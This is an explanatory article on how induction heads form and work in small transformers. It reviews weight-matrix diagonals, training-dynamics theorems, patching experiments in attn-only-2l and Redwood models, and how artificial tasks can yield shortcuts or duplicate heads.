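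Every training sequence has eight pairs, each an item followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items. The model has to predict that item's label. The researchers drew 16 different tokens for each sequence and paired them at random, so memorising pairs would not help. They also started the sequence at a random position. Training took 300 steps of 512 sequences each, with the loss computed only on the final prediction.

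There are few enough tokens to inspect all the weights. At each position, the second layer can read four kinds of information: the token, the position, and the token and position that the first head retrieved. Its query-key table therefore has 16 blocks of 32 by 32 entries, one of which is G.

Muşat and colleagues found that one diagonal in one block dominates each matrix:

| Part of the model | Dominant pattern | Effect |
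|---|---|---|
| First layer's QK matrix | a line next to the diagonal, from position to position | each position attends to the one before it |
| Second layer's QK matrix | the diagonal of G | the current token attends to the position with the same token on record |
| Output matrix | a diagonal from retrieved token to prediction | the model predicts the token that the second head retrieved |

They attribute some of the remaining noise to randomness in the starting weights and training batches. As evidence, they show an image of the matrices but don't report a diagonal accuracy.

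This model adds position vectors to the residual stream, so it could have learned to copy positions instead of tokens. It learned the K-composition route anyway, which makes it a useful, though artificial, example.

Recomputing the matrices takes some care because the paper is inconsistent about the axes. Its formula puts keys on the rows and applies softmax down the columns, which would place attention to the previous position above the diagonal. But its description of the first layer puts that attention below the diagonal, as if queries were on the rows.

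### Why training moves through so few dimensions

Muşat and colleagues then simplified the model further to prove something about its training. Items, labels and positions are now random vectors of D numbers, redrawn for each sequence, so there is no fixed vocabulary. Each attention layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the different kinds of information separate. One matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and the heads have no value or output matrices. The model has 28D² parameters, or 7,168 when D is 16.

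They proved that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the size of D. The proof has three assumptions:

- The weights start at exactly zero.
- Each step follows the average gradient over all possible data.
- The data distribution looks the same after a rotation of the items and labels, or of the positions.

The argument depends on symmetry. If rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, the rotation must also leave the average gradient unchanged. In a block that compares items with items, flipping the sign of one coordinate would flip the sign of the off-diagonal entries involving it, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates would swap their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. The average gradient for that block must therefore be a multiple of the identity matrix. For blocks that compare positions, it can also include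 a multiple of one other fixed matrix, which links each item's position to its label's position.

In experiments with ordinary training on random batches, the final weights had the predicted form, and only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first, α₃, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β₂, makes the final item attend to the label that stores the same item, so it corresponds to the diagonal of G. The third, γ₃, turns the retrieved label into the prediction. When the researchers trained only these three, the loss fell in much the same way, but slightly sooner. The limit of 19 dimensions is proved, but the evidence that three are enough is experimental.

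A second theorem covers the timing when only these three numbers can change, under stricter assumptions about the inputs. The output number γ₃ passes 1/2 first, then β₂, then α₃, and the total time grows with the square of the number of pairs. The match can develop before the previous-token attention is sharp because the untrained first head averages over all earlier positions. Its average at each label therefore already contains a little of the right item.

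In the first Timaeus run, by contrast, previous-token heads developed before induction heads. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because knowing the previous token helps only with induction in this task, whereas it has other uses in ordinary text. The theorem also concerns the growth of weights, which came before the attention patterns in the Timaeus run too.

The threshold of 1/2 is also very low. With 16 pairs, when α₃ = 1/2 the last label puts only about 5 per cent of its attention on its own item. Even if β₂ has reached 5 by then, the final item puts about 4 per cent of its attention on the right label, compared with 3.1 per cent if it attended evenly. The time given by the theorem therefore marks an early point in the circuit's growth, well before the head works reliably.

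### Does the clean diagonal depend on the simplified design?

The diagonal is probably mostly clean. The second model's assumptions force its diagonal to be perfectly even, so that evenness can't be evidence about models trained on text.

The theorem doesn't cover the first model, which has random starting weights, a fixed vocabulary and separate query and key matrices. But a similar symmetry applies because all 32 tokens play the same part in the task, so relabelling them doesn't change the distribution of the training data. Averaged over many random starts, G must therefore have one value all along the diagonal and another everywhere else. Natural language doesn't have this symmetry, since swapping "the" and "Dursley" would produce very different text.

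The first model also has far more room for its vectors. The token and position vectors and everything the heads can write span at most 256 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. Each head has 64 dimensions per vocabulary token, whereas a head in the ARENA model has one dimension for nearly 800 tokens. Muşat and colleagues point out that appending outputs, as their second model does, is equivalent to a very wide residual stream in which all the vectors are almost at right angles. Their two models are therefore more similar to each other than either is to a model trained on text.

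The task also affects how clean the diagonal is. An exact match helps on every training example, but a language model's heads also contribute to predictions where a loose match, or no match, may work better.

Testing how much each simplification contributes would take little compute, because the first model trains in only 300 steps. A researcher could repeat the run with narrower heads, or with some tokens much more common than others, and see how the diagonal accuracy changes.

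### What blurs the diagonal in models trained on text?

Some of the likely causes have direct evidence, while others are arithmetic or conjecture:

| Cause | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tokens | they match each other as well as themselves | some overlap follows from the size of the heads; its pattern in G is conjecture |
| Rare tokens | their rows may be weak or point to the wrong source | conjecture |
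| Layer normalisation | it can change which source wins | follows from the arithmetic; size unmeasured |
| A previous-token head that also attends elsewhere | the record of the previous token is weaker | observed in Anthropic's model |
| Several layer 0 heads feeding one induction head | one head's matrix shows only part of the match | measured |

The rows of G for rare tokens get little training. A token that makes up one in ten million of the 22 billion tokens used to train attn-only-2l would appear about 2,200 times, and its row matters only when the token recurs within the same context. Diagonal accuracy gives such a token as much weight as "the". Reporting accuracy separately for common and rare tokens would show whether the failures are mostly on rare tokens, where they do little harm.

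Layer normalisation affects queries and keys differently. On the query side, it multiplies a whole row of scores by one positive number, which sharpens or flattens the attention but doesn't change which source scores highest. On the key side, it multiplies each source's score by its own factor, which can change the order. If the match scores 4 and another source scores 3, multiplying only the second score by 1.5 raises it to 4.5, above the match. This can't happen in the ARENA model, so its diagonal accuracy is easier to interpret.

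**Stray attention in layer 0** can weaken a match even if G is perfect. The previous-token head in Anthropic's model also attends somewhat to the current token and the token two positions back. If a match in G scores 10 and every other entry is 0, a previous-token head that gives only 80 per cent of its attention to the previous position reduces the match's score to 8. In a context of 2,048 tokens, the matching position's share of the induction head's attention would fall from about 91 to about 59 per cent.

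Judging a match from one pair of heads is risky because several heads can contribute. Two of the induction heads in Anthropic's model, for example, also read from a second layer 0 head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) similarly found many-to-many connections between previous-token heads and induction heads in a model trained on an artificial task.

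In these cases, the attention score contains one matrix like G for each layer 0 head, weighted by how strongly that head attends to each earlier token. As with copying, the sum of two heads' matrices can have a clean diagonal even when neither matrix does alone. Two of the four Timaeus runs have a pair of previous-token heads, so a fair test of those runs would add the pair's matrices before measuring the diagonal.

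## How much of the heads' behaviour does the simple rule explain?

The simple rule for an induction head is to find an earlier copy of the current token, attend to the token after it and copy that token. In tests at Redwood, attention that follows this rule reproduced about two thirds of the effect of a trained induction head. Matching on two tokens as well as one raised the share to about three quarters, and other experiments have identified some of the rest.

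### Replacing a head's attention with the rule

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described the test in a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues. The Redwood researchers replaced one head's attention scores in a trained two-layer model with idealised scores that follow a stated rule, and kept the rest of the model as it was. They then compared the result with ablating the head:

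share recovered = (loss with the head ablated − loss with the rule) / (loss with the head ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.00, ablating the head raises it to 3.10, and the rule lowers it to 3.035. The rule then recovers 0.065 of the 0.10 increase, or 65 per cent.

The rule for the previous-token head was to attend only to the preceding position. This recovered 99 per cent of the difference, so any attention the trained head gives to other positions hardly affects the average loss.

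For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token of the text and to any token that came right after an earlier copy of the current one. The rule includes the first token because trained induction heads attend to it when nothing matches. This rule recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, so that the second B in A B C … A B attends to C, recovered roughly another 10 percentage points.

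Scherlis doesn't break down the remaining quarter. It could include matches on three or more tokens, or on similar tokens instead of identical ones. When several earlier positions match, the trained head may also attend more to one of them, perhaps the most recent. It may attend only weakly to a match when the token that followed is unlikely to come up again, in which case the rule would find the right position but copy from it too strongly.

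The 65 per cent is a share of the head's contribution to loss, which is only 0.10 in the example above. Most of what the model has learned, such as which tokens commonly follow each other, is outside the calculation. The test also covers only where the head attends, not how well it copies, because the head kept its trained OV circuit. Since the measure is an average, tokens that the rule predicts better than the trained head can cancel out tokens that it predicts worse.

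### Longer patterns in attn-only-2l

Eoin Farrell's post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* examines longer matches in attn-only-2l, the two-layer model that Neel Nanda trained. Its previous-token head is 0.3 and its induction head is 1.6. A third head, 0.0, spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, with the most on the token two places back. Farrell calls it the look-back-two head. (In Redwood's model, 0.0 is the previous-token head.)

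Farrell gave the model sequences of random tokens of the form … A X B … C X D … A X. Both B and D have followed X, so a head that matches only the current token has no reason to prefer either. A head that also takes the preceding A into account should choose B. To make the task harder, Farrell put more shared tokens between A and B, and the same ones between C and D. Each row of the table averages 1,000 random sequences:

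| Pattern length | Final tokens | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit difference, B minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | A X | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | A X Y | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | A X Y Z | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | A X Y Z W | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The first row is an ordinary induction test, because only B has followed the current token. From the second row on, the model has to use context further back. It still slightly prefers B when A is three places before the last token, but not when A is four places back. Farrell's written-out example for length 5 has four shared tokens, which is length 6 by the post's own way of counting.

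A logit difference of 2.65 means that B is about 14 times as probable as D, but the average probabilities in that row differ only by a factor of five. Both can hold because averaging logits gives the typical ratio, while a few sequences with high probabilities can dominate an average of probabilities.

The model still copies at length 6, where B and D together get 0.096, compared with 0.078 at length 3, but it no longer distinguishes the two sources. The slightly negative difference may come from the order of the patterns. Farrell notes that this induction head slightly favours later positions, which helps D because it comes second. At length 3, Farrell also tried the reverse order and found a similar result, with a slightly higher probability for B. Averaging both orders at every length would remove most of this bias.

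#### Which layer 0 heads make the difference?

Farrell then used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another. The two runs differed in a single token: the final pattern began with A in one, making B the right answer, and with C in the other, making D right. For each head, Farrell measured how far the patch moved the logit difference between B and D from its value in one run toward its value in the other.

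The induction head mattered at every length. At length 3, both the previous-token head and the look-back-two head mattered. At lengths 4 and 5, the look-back-two head was the most important head in layer 0, and the previous-token head mattered less. This fits the attention patterns, because at length 3, A is right before the last token, where both heads can attend to it. In longer patterns, A is further back, where the previous-token head hardly attends.

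In Farrell's explanation, the layer 0 heads contribute to both the query at the last token, which describes the recent context, and the key at B, which describes the context there. The patching supports only the claim about the query. The two runs are identical up to the final pattern, and a left-to-right model cannot use later tokens, so the keys at B and D are the same in both runs. To test the keys, a researcher would have to change the A before B.

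Anthropic's corrected composition figure is consistent with this part of the explanation because it shows a similar layer 0 head feeding the keys of two induction heads.

#### Does the order of the tokens matter?

A head that averages several tokens may record which tokens came before a position without recording their order well. Farrell tested this with the sequence A Y X B C X Y D, shown twice and followed by Y A X. Before the final Y A X, B and Y each follow X twice, and the pair A X never occurs, so there is no exact two-token match. But A and Y both come shortly before X in the pattern that leads to B, in the opposite order.

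The model preferred B to Y by 5.61 logits. Farrell takes this as inconclusive evidence that the look-back-two head isn't very sensitive to order. The preference is much larger than the 1.37 logits for length-4 patterns in the correct order, but the two tests differ in other ways, such as how often the pattern appears.

Part of the reason may be that the scrambled ending suits this head unusually well. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a companion post, Farrell ran the model on position vectors alone. The look-back-two head then gave about 0.59 of its attention to the token two places back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the one before those. With these weights, the head's record at B, which follows A Y X, is 0.28X + 0.59Y + 0.10A. The induction head compares it with the record at the last token:

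| Ending | Record at the last token | Overlap with the record at B |
|---|---|---|
| Y A X (scrambled) | 0.28A + 0.59Y | 0.38 |
| A Y X (correct order) | 0.28Y + 0.59A | 0.22 |

The scrambled ending has the larger overlap because B is one place further along than the last token, so the same head weights the same context differently at the two positions. This calculation treats different tokens as unrelated and leaves out the trained query and key weights, as well as the previous-token head, which would favour the correct order. Still, a fair test of order would compare the two endings, and Farrell reports only the scrambled one.

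In theory, a two-layer transformer can match ordered context exactly. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes parameters that do this for the last k tokens. One layer 0 head averages the k tokens before each position, with attention weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, the largest for the oldest token. For two tokens, P Q becomes 0.75P + 0.25Q and Q P becomes 0.75Q + 0.25P, so the average depends on the order of the tokens.

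A second head in layer 0 covers the current token and the k − 1 tokens before it. This removes the one-place mismatch in the calculation above, so the layer 1 head can compare the two records directly. If the scores are large enough, only exact matches receive attention. The construction also uses MLP blocks and layer normalisation, so it doesn't establish that an attention-only model could do the same. It also doesn't show that training would find such weights.

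### The first position is an exception

In attn-only-2l, the position of the first A B in the text affects induction, although under the simple rule it shouldn't. When a start token comes first and A B follows at positions 1 and 2, the model gives B an average probability of 0.055 after the next A. When Farrell left out the start token, so that A was at position 0, the probability fell to about 7.2 in a million. Induction had failed completely, since even a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would give B about 20 in a million.

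Farrell thinks the likely cause is that every training sequence began with a start token, so the heads were never trained on an ordinary token at position 0. When attention is computed from position vectors alone, the previous-token head fails to attend from position 1 to position 0. Its attention appears normal when token embeddings are included, so the problem may instead be in what the head copies from position 0, or in how the induction head matches it.

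The comparison changes two things, because the failing sequence has A at position 0 and no start token. Putting an unrelated token at position 0 and A B at positions 1 and 2 would separate their effects.

The answer matters for anyone who runs the usual induction-score code on this model without adding a start token. If only the token at position 0 is affected, a block of 50 tokens loses about one match in 50 and the score hardly changes. If the missing start token disrupts induction throughout, the score could be close to zero even though the model has a working induction head.

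### What information do Redwood's induction heads use?

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the circuit in a Redwood model with two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. In path patching, researchers list which routes from the input tokens to the prediction they believe matter, then feed the real text through those routes and another text through all the others. If the list is complete, the prediction shouldn't change.

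They ran this on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the absolute change in loss on each token. They counted no change as 100 per cent explained, and the average change from feeding unrelated text through both induction heads, 0.702, as 0 per cent.

They started from the simple account and added routes in three steps:

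| Information that reaches the induction heads | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Current token in the queries, attended token in the values, previous-token head's output in the keys | 28.2% |
| The current, attended and preceding tokens, also as re-encoded by other layer 0 heads | 48.6% |
| A window of three tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| The attended token itself in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

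The first step, which allows this re-encoding, gained the most. Re-encoding makes the circuit less tidy, but it doesn't change the rule the heads follow.

The second step allows longer matches. The researchers had noticed that another layer 0 head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, like the look-back-two head in attn-only-2l. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The gain of 6.6 points is similar to the 10 points in Scherlis's test. When Redwood's researchers widened the context to three tokens in a causal scrubbing experiment on a similar model, their result also improved, from 62 to 76 per cent.

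The 28 per cent here is consistent with the 65 per cent in the substitution test. Scherlis's rule set the head's attention directly to the right position and left its values intact, whereas path patching removes information that the head uses to find that position and to copy from it. The scoring is also stricter, because it uses the average absolute change in loss. If a change raises the loss on one token by 0.4 and lowers it on another by 0.4, the average loss stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.4.

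A high score shows only that the listed routes are sufficient. If three components did the same job and the model's output followed the majority, a list that included only two of them would still score 100 per cent.

#### Copying without a match

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where their account still failed. Without the unlisted routes through head 1.5, the model was worse at predicting names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport". Induction can't explain all of these cases, because the token just before the name was often different from the one before its earlier appearance.

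The researchers propose that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and copies them. For example, a text that has mentioned Brazil once will probably mention it again. The head's attention patterns show parroting for "Brazil" and "UFC". Copying heads in one-layer models do much the same, so head 1.5 seems to combine this kind of copying with induction.

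Parroting requires the keys of head 1.5 to identify the attended token itself, not just its predecessor. Allowing this produced the last gain in the table, 18.3 points. But the same information would also let the head do induction more selectively, for example by ignoring a match when the next token is a common word, so some of the gain may come from that instead. The attention patterns are better evidence for parroting, because the head attends to those names even without a match.

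Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the three-token version on two subsets of the text. Calculated from their figures, the share explained is 76 per cent on tokens where induction is likely to help and 46 per cent on tokens that repeat an uncommon earlier token for any reason. The same calculation gives 44 per cent for the full text, not 55, and the baseline is 0.432 instead of 0.702, so the subset test probably covers only head 1.5. The comparison between the subsets still suggests that the account works much better for induction than for the head's other copying.

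One example shows that induction can also make predictions worse. After "Newport Folk", the model predicts "Folk" at the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz". The patched model, which is less capable of induction, gives "Jazz" a higher probability. An explanation of the head has to account for such errors too, which is a good reason to count both the predictions that improve and those that get worse.

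### Do other models match more than one token?

Olsson and colleagues define the behaviour in terms of the "current and/or recent tokens", which allows for longer matches. The Timaeus work goes further and counts any repeated sequence as an induction pattern, whatever its length. In their 2024 study of that model, Wang and colleagues could explain almost all of the predictions they used to classify each head, in some cases only after checking by hand.

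Wang and colleagues examined the predictions where each head matters most, while Redwood's 65 per cent also covers the many tokens where an induction head makes a small difference, so the two results can't be compared directly. The Timaeus check for induction doesn't show how many tokens the head matched.

The blank-filling (masked diffusion) models in *Induction in Both Directions* provide better evidence on match length. Besides the main layer 0 heads, they have weaker ones that attend two places away. With no matching neighbours around the blank, repetition improved the prediction by 0.03 nats (the unit of log-probability). One matching neighbour on each side raised this to 2.28 nats and two on each side raised it to 4.29, while longer matches added almost nothing.

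The second neighbour helped in this test even though there was no competing source to rule out, because a longer match gets a higher score and draws more attention away from irrelevant positions. Longer matching can therefore be useful even where the simple rule already points to the right token. Ablating one of the weaker heads raised the loss by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats, compared with about 2 for one of the main heads.

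In larger models, different induction heads can specialise in matches of different lengths. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two induction heads in GPT-2 small, using a method that splits a layer's output into features. Many of the leading features of head 5.1 respond only after at least two matching tokens, while head 5.5 mainly handles shorter matches. The evidence is a reading of each head's top ten features. By contrast, head 1.6 in attn-only-2l handles every length that Farrell tested.

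Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how match length affects attention in Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on ordinary prose. Across all its heads, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.71 times the usual attention for its distance, rising to 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. As in the small models, most of the gain comes from the second token.

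Oskin also found copying that match length can't explain. Sixteen heads in the middle layers of Mistral-7B copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they copy from the occurrence with the longest match only about half the time. In roughly a tenth of cases, they copy from a different one and predict correctly where the longest match would give the wrong token. In about four fifths of those cases, the tokens just before the copied occurrence don't match at all. For example, the heads complete "to pay the" with "coach" because "to tell the coach" appears earlier in the same scene.

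Oskin selected these cases for disagreeing with the longest match, so the heads ignore the preceding tokens less often in general than they do here. Mistral-7B also has MLP blocks and many more layers, so its heads can use much more information about the context than any head in a two-layer attention-only model.

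## When does training on artificial tasks produce a different circuit?

Small transformers trained on artificial sequences usually learn the standard induction circuit unless a simpler rule predicts the answer equally well. In that case, they often learn the simpler rule, and the resulting heads may still pass an induction test. In some training runs, they learn nothing useful, even when induction would solve the task.

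### Why use made-up sequences?

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model predicts a word by copying it from earlier in the text or by using an association memorised in training. After "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", the next word is probably "Susie". A model can find it by looking up the earlier "Granny", but it may also have memorised the pair. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) uses this example to explain the appeal of artificial tasks, where the designer controls what a model can memorise. Such tasks also need little compute, and a typical run in the paper takes about a minute on one consumer graphics card.

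An artificial task is a good test of induction only if no easier rule solves it. A designer has to watch for at least four:

- The model memorises pairs. If A always comes before B, it has no need to look back.
- The model recognises the source by itself. If the token to look for has a marker or an unusual average value, a head can find it without comparing it with the current token.
- The model looks back only for certain tokens. This can happen if the same few tokens play the part of A in every sequence.
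- The model counts. If the second copy always starts the same number of positions after the first, a head can attend at that distance and ignore the tokens.

Gonon and colleagues' task blocks all four by using random vectors instead of tokens. The context is a row of vectors e₁ to e_T, all from the same normal distribution. A program picks a position t at random, and the final vector, the query, is

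q = eₜ / c² + noise

The model's target is W eₜ₊₁ plus a little noise, where W is a fixed matrix the model can learn during training. With c = 1.2, each entry of the query has a correlation of 0.69 with the same entry of its match. The noise in the query gives it the same distribution as the other vectors, so the model can identify position t only from this correlation.

### What happens if the model can memorise pairs?

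Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how much memorisation holds induction back. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply that token's partner. Common tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorise. Rare tokens effectively never recur in later sequences, so the model has to find their partners from the context.

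Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens. Let v be the share of questions about common tokens in which the partner isn't the usual one. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient that trains the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of what it would otherwise be. If r and v are both 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. If both are zero, memory answers every question and almost nothing pushes the model towards induction.

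The proof assumes strong memorisation, a large vocabulary and orthogonal token embeddings, so the exact fraction won't carry over to a language model. But the order of events matches the first Timaeus run, where the model learned common token sequences well before induction. Repetition within the context instead increases the gradient for induction, by a factor of about b when the relevant pair appears b times among many unrelated pairs.

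In the model that Musat and colleagues trained, four components of the weights grew noticeably. Three form the standard circuit, and the fourth stores memorised pairs. With only the first three, the model correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions that need the context, compared with 77 per cent for the intact model. Removing any one of those three as well reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less. With only the fourth, the model got 99 per cent of the memorised pairs right and 1 per cent of the others.

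### Can a head pass the test by counting?

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) measured the counting shortcut directly in *Phase Space Attention*. The paper proposes a new attention mechanism, but its tasks and ordinary baseline models are informative on their own. In one task, each sequence of 128 tokens contains a random passage and one repeat of it. When every passage had the same length, always copying from the same distance predicted every scored token correctly. When the lengths varied between 24 and 48 tokens, the best single distance predicted 6.5 per cent of scored tokens correctly, compared with 0.8 per cent for guessing.

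If a model's training repeats all had the same length and the test uses that length too, a high induction score is weak evidence of an induction circuit, because a head that always attends a fixed distance back could also score well. This is much less of a concern for a model trained on ordinary text, where always attending exactly 49 places back, for example, wouldn't help prediction. Testing with a different block length would show whether a head relies on a fixed distance.

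Maitra and colleagues randomised the length for this reason. They also fitted a linear readout to the first layer's output to see whether that output already contained the answer. In 24 ordinary models with two to 16 layers, the readout predicted the next token correctly 0.86 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, as we would expect from the two-layer circuit. The researchers call these models only "composition-like" because they did not patch the candidate induction heads to test the link.

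### Letters in blocks of six

The letter models described earlier were trained on a task that favors counting positions. Each 24-letter training sequence is a random block of six letters repeated four times. When predicting the seventh letter or any later one, a head that attends five places back always finds the right letter. Induction does slightly worse because the model predicts the seventh letter while at the sixth, which usually hasn't appeared before, so there is nothing to match.

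The experiment compared three attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters each: an ordinary one-layer model, a one-layer model with blended keys (as in Anthropic's experiment) and a two-layer model. In the model with blended keys, two of the four heads copied the letter five places back. The other two, which the experimenter calls "anti-induction" heads, lowered the probability of the last few letters. The direct path from the current letter to the prediction also made repeating that letter less likely.

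Ruling out letters helps here because a block has only six. Ordinary text has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so ruling out three or four would help very little.

The same suppression makes the models fail on some valid inputs, such as the block AABBCC. Only one block in 17,576 has this form, so the models saw about 146 examples in 2.56 million training sequences. On such blocks, the two-layer model's loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31, and the loss of the model with blended keys rose from 1.24 to 2.31. Suppression accounts for only part of these increases. These blocks would also be harder for an induction head, because each letter has two different successors.

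The two-layer model has part of the standard circuit. The eigenvalues suggest that one layer 0 head feeds the layer 1 heads through their keys. But the model's behaviour on a new kind of input doesn't look like induction. The experimenter gave the models 12 letters, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the average loss on two possible continuations:

| Next 12 letters | One layer with blended keys | Two layers |
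|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

An induction head should do better on the second continuation, because every letter after the first follows the same letter it followed last time. In the first continuation, this pattern breaks halfway through, because T was originally followed by A. Yet the two-layer model gave the first continuation a much higher probability. Its loss on the second was 6.42, about twice that of a uniform guess among 26 letters (3.26), which means it confidently predicted the wrong letters.

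The experimenter suggests, with less confidence than for the other models, that this model copies the first appearance of the next letter. Its attention probably depends more on position than on the current letter. The two continuations never differed during training, because all the blocks in a sequence were the same.

### Which tasks produce the standard roles?

Gonon and colleagues found both roles in every model that learned the random-vector task. Their default models have two layers of nine heads each and follow the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 3. Both designs include feed-forward blocks, so these models aren't attention-only.

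In one run with eight context vectors, no head had a clear role at step 120. By step 200, the layer 0 heads attended to the previous vector and the layer 1 heads attended to the vector after the match. The loss dropped over the same period. One-layer models never solved the task, while models with 2 to 32 layers did.

When the researchers averaged the attention of all nine heads in each layer, most of it still fell on the expected positions. Most of the 18 heads must therefore share the two roles. The task requires only one skill, so the spare heads have nothing else to learn. In the Timaeus models, which were trained on text, most heads do something else.

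The heads seem to have learned a general rule. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed.

Their mathematical analysis covers less of the circuit. It uses an attention-only model, but it fixes the first layer as a perfect previous-token head and trains only the matching step of the second layer, so it can't explain why a previous-token head forms. Under further conditions, they prove that successful training makes the second-layer head's attention increasingly concentrated on the correct position.

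Singh and colleagues also used Omniglot, with two-layer attention-only models. A sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A" shows two characters with their labels and then repeats one character, and the model has to give that character's label. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorise them. For a while it was right half the time, because it had learned to choose between the two labels in the context but not which one was correct. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as the induction heads formed. It also generalised well to characters and label pairs not seen in training.

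The fixed layout of these sequences affected the first layer. Each label's position has to store information about the character before it. The second character's position doesn't need to store the label before it, and the previous-token heads don't reliably copy that label there. An ordinary previous-token score, which averages over all positions, would therefore underestimate these heads.

### Why do several induction heads form?

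All eight layer 1 heads in Singh and colleagues' model showed some induction. The strongest, head 3, reached about 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven switched off, and the other seven together reached about the same without it. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that most of them do nothing.

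To test whether the model needs so many layer 1 heads, the researchers retrained it from the same starting weights with only one of them active throughout, repeating this for each head. Every version learned the task, but later than the full model, so the extra heads seem to speed up training without being necessary.

Head 3 was the quickest to learn alone and also the first to form in the full model, so it may have formed first because it learns fastest. But speed doesn't explain the rest of the order. Head 1 formed second in the full model, even though it was the third slowest to learn alone. The researchers suggest that it formed sooner because head 3 was already there.

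Singh and colleagues also found duplicates in the first layer, where any one of three previous-token heads could lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. By the end of training, these heads affected the output almost entirely through the second layer. Cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, they had helped with predictions directly.

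The researchers also held selected activations at chosen values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They identified three parts of the circuit that develop smoothly and interact to produce the sudden jump in accuracy. One part copies the label to the output, which earlier work had often treated as easy.

#### Which predictions count in training?

Duplication also depends on which predictions count towards the loss. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) trained two-layer models with feed-forward blocks, layer normalisation, and one, two, four or eight heads per layer. Each sequence has a start token, a row of random tokens, a token that refers back to one of them, and the token that followed that earlier one.

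The heads mostly duplicated each other when the training loss included only the final prediction. When the loss also included the predictions on the random tokens, with a weight of 0.2, more second-layer heads gave over 90 per cent of their attention to the start token at positions where nothing could be predicted.

When the current token has no earlier match, copying a random token makes the prediction worse, but training penalises this only if the loss includes those positions. A language model's loss includes every position, which may be why Anthropic's induction heads attend to the START token when nothing matches. A head can do induction without attending to START in these cases.

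The attention function matters too. Models whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1 formed fewer resting heads. Varre and colleagues also proved that training a simplified attention head with a classification loss pushes softmax attention towards a single token, even when a more even spread would work just as well.

In their main set-up, the token that refers back is a separate symbol that always stands for the earlier token, rather than a copy of it, so the model has to learn 50 such pairings. An induction head in this model should match each symbol with its partner instead of a token with itself. Its query-key matrix therefore needn't have a strong diagonal, and the head could fail the usual test on repeated random tokens. The researchers also tried exact copies, which typically led to more resting heads.

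### Does the position encoding decide the outcome?

On the tasks without a counting shortcut, the position encoding seems to matter less than the data. Gonon and colleagues found the same two roles in their Llama 3 models, which use rotary encoding, and in their GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models could have copied positions instead of tokens, but their layer 0 heads attend to the previous token, as K-composition requires. The 32-token model described earlier also uses K-composition.

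Varre and colleagues tried adding position vectors to the token embeddings, concatenating them, and leaving them out. Models without position vectors could still solve the task, and they formed more resting heads than the other models.

The positional encoding matters more when a model can also solve the task by counting back a fixed number of positions. Rotary encoding makes such a rule easy to express because it lets an attention score depend on the distance between two positions. The letter models used fixed sinusoidal encodings in their queries and keys, which can do the same. Neither encoding gives counting an advantage if the distance changes from one sequence to the next.

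### Some models never learn the task

An ordinary two-layer model can fail even when the standard circuit would work. Maitra and colleagues predicted that one would succeed on sequences of 14 pairs, and tested it with three seeds. It got 3.6 per cent right after 3,000 steps and 2.4 per cent after 9,000, below the 7.1 per cent expected from guessing.

The task itself was learnable in that time, since a one-layer model that could learn to mix each key with the previous key got every answer right within 3,000 steps. So the difficulty was probably in building the shifted key out of two attention layers.

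It is less clear why this model failed when others succeeded. Its residual stream has only 64 dimensions, compared with 288 in Gonon and colleagues' models and 2,048 in the 32-token model. Width is one possible explanation, but the tasks and training methods also differ. Maitra and colleagues' ordinary attention reached 99 per cent in 500 steps on another task, with random distances. They don't claim that two layers can't learn the 14-pair version.

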